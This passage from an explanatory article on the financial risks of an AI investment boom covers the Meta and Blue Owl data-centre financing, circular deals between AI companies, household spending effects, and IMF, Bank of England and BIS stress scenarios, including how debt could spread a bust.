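1. Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build and own the campus, at a cost of about $27 billion. The Blue Owl funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%.
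2. The Blue Owl side raises most of its money by selling bonds, chiefly to the asset manager PIMCO, which invests for pension funds, insurers and savers.
3. Meta agrees to rent the whole campus once it is ready. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can extend it.
4. The joint venture uses Meta's rent to repay the bondholders with interest.
5. Meta guarantees part of the campus's value for the first 16 years. If it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, it pays the difference, up to a limit.

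The bonds don't count as Meta's debt, and Meta can leave after a few years if it no longer needs the space. But the guarantee leaves Meta with much of the risk. If the agreed value were $20 billion when Meta left and the campus could be sold for only $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion, unless the guarantee's limit was lower. It would probably owe this at a bad time, because data centres are likely to lose value when demand for AI is weak.

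Bondholders are fairly safe as long as Meta is the tenant, since its advertising business can pay the rent even if its AI products fail. A similar structure is much riskier when the tenant is an AI laboratory, which can pay the rent only from AI revenue or investors' money.

Loans and investments between AI companies add to the danger. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 circular financing deals since 2023 that involved $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors got promises of $1.4 trillion in future sales. An investor that also supplies a company can lose its stake, its loan and its future sales if that company fails, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk".

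### How much households would cut back

People spend less when their shares lose value, even if they never sell them. In 2021, the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated that a household's yearly spending changes by about 3 cents for every dollar its shares gain or lose. They compared US counties where residents owned a lot of shares with counties where they owned few. This helped them separate the effect of share prices from the effect of good economic news, which can raise both share prices and spending but reaches every county.

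In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, who had just stepped down as the IMF's second-in-command, calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost US households more than $20 trillion and take 3.5 percentage points off the growth of their spending. That is a reduction in spending of about 3 to 4 cents per dollar of lost wealth, similar to the earlier estimate.

If American households lost $10 trillion on their shares, their spending would fall by about $300 billion a year, or about 1% of US output. Foreigners own nearly a fifth of US shares, so if the whole US market lost $10 trillion, American households would lose about $8 trillion and cut their spending by $240 billion.

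The richest tenth of US households own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. This helps explain why the effect is only 3 cents, since rich people can lose a lot of money without changing how they live. This concentration also makes the economy more dependent on the spending of people who own AI shares.

The cut in spending builds up over a year or two, so a brief fall in share prices does little harm. The $2.5 trillion lost on 5 November would reduce yearly spending by up to $75 billion, about 0.2% of US output, but only if prices never recovered.

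AI companies would also build less. Suppose they cut their US spending by $300 billion, half of which would have gone on imported chips and equipment. US output would then fall by another $150 billion, or about 0.5%. Together with the $300 billion drop in household spending, that is about 1.4% of output, not counting spending cuts by people who lose their jobs. The US economy normally grows by about 2% a year, so a shock of this size could cause a mild recession but not, by itself, a severe one.

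### What official institutions estimate

The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* included three scenarios for AI. In the best one, widespread use of AI raises productivity, and growth stays strong without much inflation. In another, AI works as promised but chipmakers can't meet demand, which temporarily raises inflation and interest rates. In the worst, AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than expected, and investors lose confidence. US investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. ifeng reports that the IMF did not say which scenario was most likely.

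Published accounts differ on how much damage the worst case would do. 葛 (2026), in *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济*, reports that it would lower world output by up to 0.4%, investment by 1.3% and consumption by 0.6% by 2028. Posttoday's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026) puts the output loss at 1.1%, while ifeng, citing the Wall Street Journal, says growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower.

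At today's prices, a loss of 0.4% of world output is about $500 billion a year, and a loss of 1.3% is about $1.6 trillion. The smaller loss would be hard to notice in most countries. If the world economy would otherwise have grown by about 3% in 2028, the larger loss would cut growth to below 2%, which has happened only a few times since 1970.

The IMF also tested whether banks could cope with a slowdown in AI combined with turmoil in bond markets. Banks as a whole could, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital (shareholders' funding that absorbs losses) than regulators require, compared with 18% in the previous year's test. Because the test combined two shocks, the 22% doesn't show what an AI bust would do alone.

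The Bank of England has focused on borrowing. In December 2025 it said that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that a fall in share prices could therefore lead to losses on loans as well. That year it also tested the seven largest banks against a scenario in which UK output fell by 5% and house prices by 28%, and found that all of them could keep lending. The scenario did not involve AI, but it was much harsher than the losses the IMF describes.

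In January 2026, the BIS found that US AI investment had risen about as much, relative to the size of the economy, as investment did in the shale oil boom of the 2010s, and about half as much as computer investment did in the 1990s. It also found that private lenders charged AI companies roughly the same interest rates as other borrowers, while shareholders were paying for extraordinary growth. Either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating future profits. Spending has risen a lot since then, so the comparison with shale probably understates today's boom.

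### Why debt makes a bust worse

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that turn out to be worth $60 billion. If shareholders provided all the money, they lose $40 billion and few others lose money. If shareholders provided only $20 billion and banks lent the other $80 billion, shareholders lose everything they put in and the banks lose $20 billion.

A bank's loss can then force a much larger cut in lending. Say that one bank made the whole $80 billion loan as part of an $800 billion loan book, and that it has $80 billion of capital, exactly the 10% of its loans that it must keep. After losing $20 billion, it has $780 billion of loans and $60 billion of capital, enough to support only $600 billion of loans. Unless it can raise more capital, it has to shrink its lending by $180 billion, nine times its loss. Some of the borrowers it turns away will be builders or shops with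 no connection to AI.

The last two large US crashes fit this account. The S&P 500 lost about half its value between 2000 and 2002, and slightly more than half between 2007 and 2009. US output barely fell in the 2001 recession but dropped by about 4% in the later one, after banks and households had borrowed heavily against houses. Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor also found, in 17 countries since 1870, that bubbles accompanied by rapid credit growth did far more harm than those without it.

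The 2001 downturn involved debt as well as shares, since telecoms companies had borrowed heavily and many went bankrupt. The US central bank also cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. The recession may have been mild as much because of those cuts as because debt was limited.

AI now falls somewhere between these two cases. Shareholders would still take most of the first losses, because the biggest builders are profitable and AI laboratories have raised most of their money by selling shares. But each year of borrowing moves more of the risk to lenders.

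### Would the losses stay contained?

People who expect the damage to be contained can point to October, when chip shares fell by about a sixth and the S&P 500 hardly moved. Athanasios Vamvakidis of the IMF says shares outside AI have had mixed results this year. They have not risen on AI enthusiasm, so they have less to lose when it fades. Atsi Sheth, of the rating agency Moody's, says the large hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash. Some assets would also remain useful after a bust. A buyer could acquire a data centre cheaply from a bankrupt owner and rent it out at a profit, as happened with fibre-optic cable after 2002.

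Weaker companies are a bigger concern than the hyperscalers. Of the $650 billion of debt in the IMF's 14 deals, about $320 billion is on the balance sheets of the companies that received the money, and a handful of them account for most of the financing. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* describes how the IMF distinguishes these companies from "core" ones, such as chipmakers with large profits and full order books. If the weaker companies failed, the damage could spread beyond their investors, because the core companies have counted on selling to them.

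Investors have also borrowed to buy shares. According to Stan, hedge funds' share positions and margin loans (money borrowed against shares the investor owns) add up to about 15% of the yearly output of advanced economies. When prices fall, lenders ask these investors for more cash, and those who can't provide it have to sell whatever they can, including shares unrelated to AI.

The losses would also cross borders. 葛 reports that share prices in advanced Asian economies move most closely with AI shares, while those in Britain and the euro area follow them less closely. But investors in many countries, including those whose own markets are less sensitive, bought far more shares in the American AI giants between 2022 and 2026. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), the IMF's head, says "the losses could spread around the world" if a correction ran through companies that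 have borrowed heavily and depend on each other.

The damage is more likely to be contained if the fall comes soon and is gradual. An early fall would cause lenders smaller losses than one after several more years of borrowing, and a gradual fall would give companies time to cancel projects before they had spent the money. The damage is less likely to be contained if inflation is still high when the fall comes. In 2001 the US central bank could cut interest rates quickly. Vamvakidis warns that governments now have little room to spend more, and that central banks will stay focused on inflation unless the shock itself pushes prices down. An AI bust might push prices down by reducing demand, but with oil above $100 a barrel, central banks could take months to be sure that it had.
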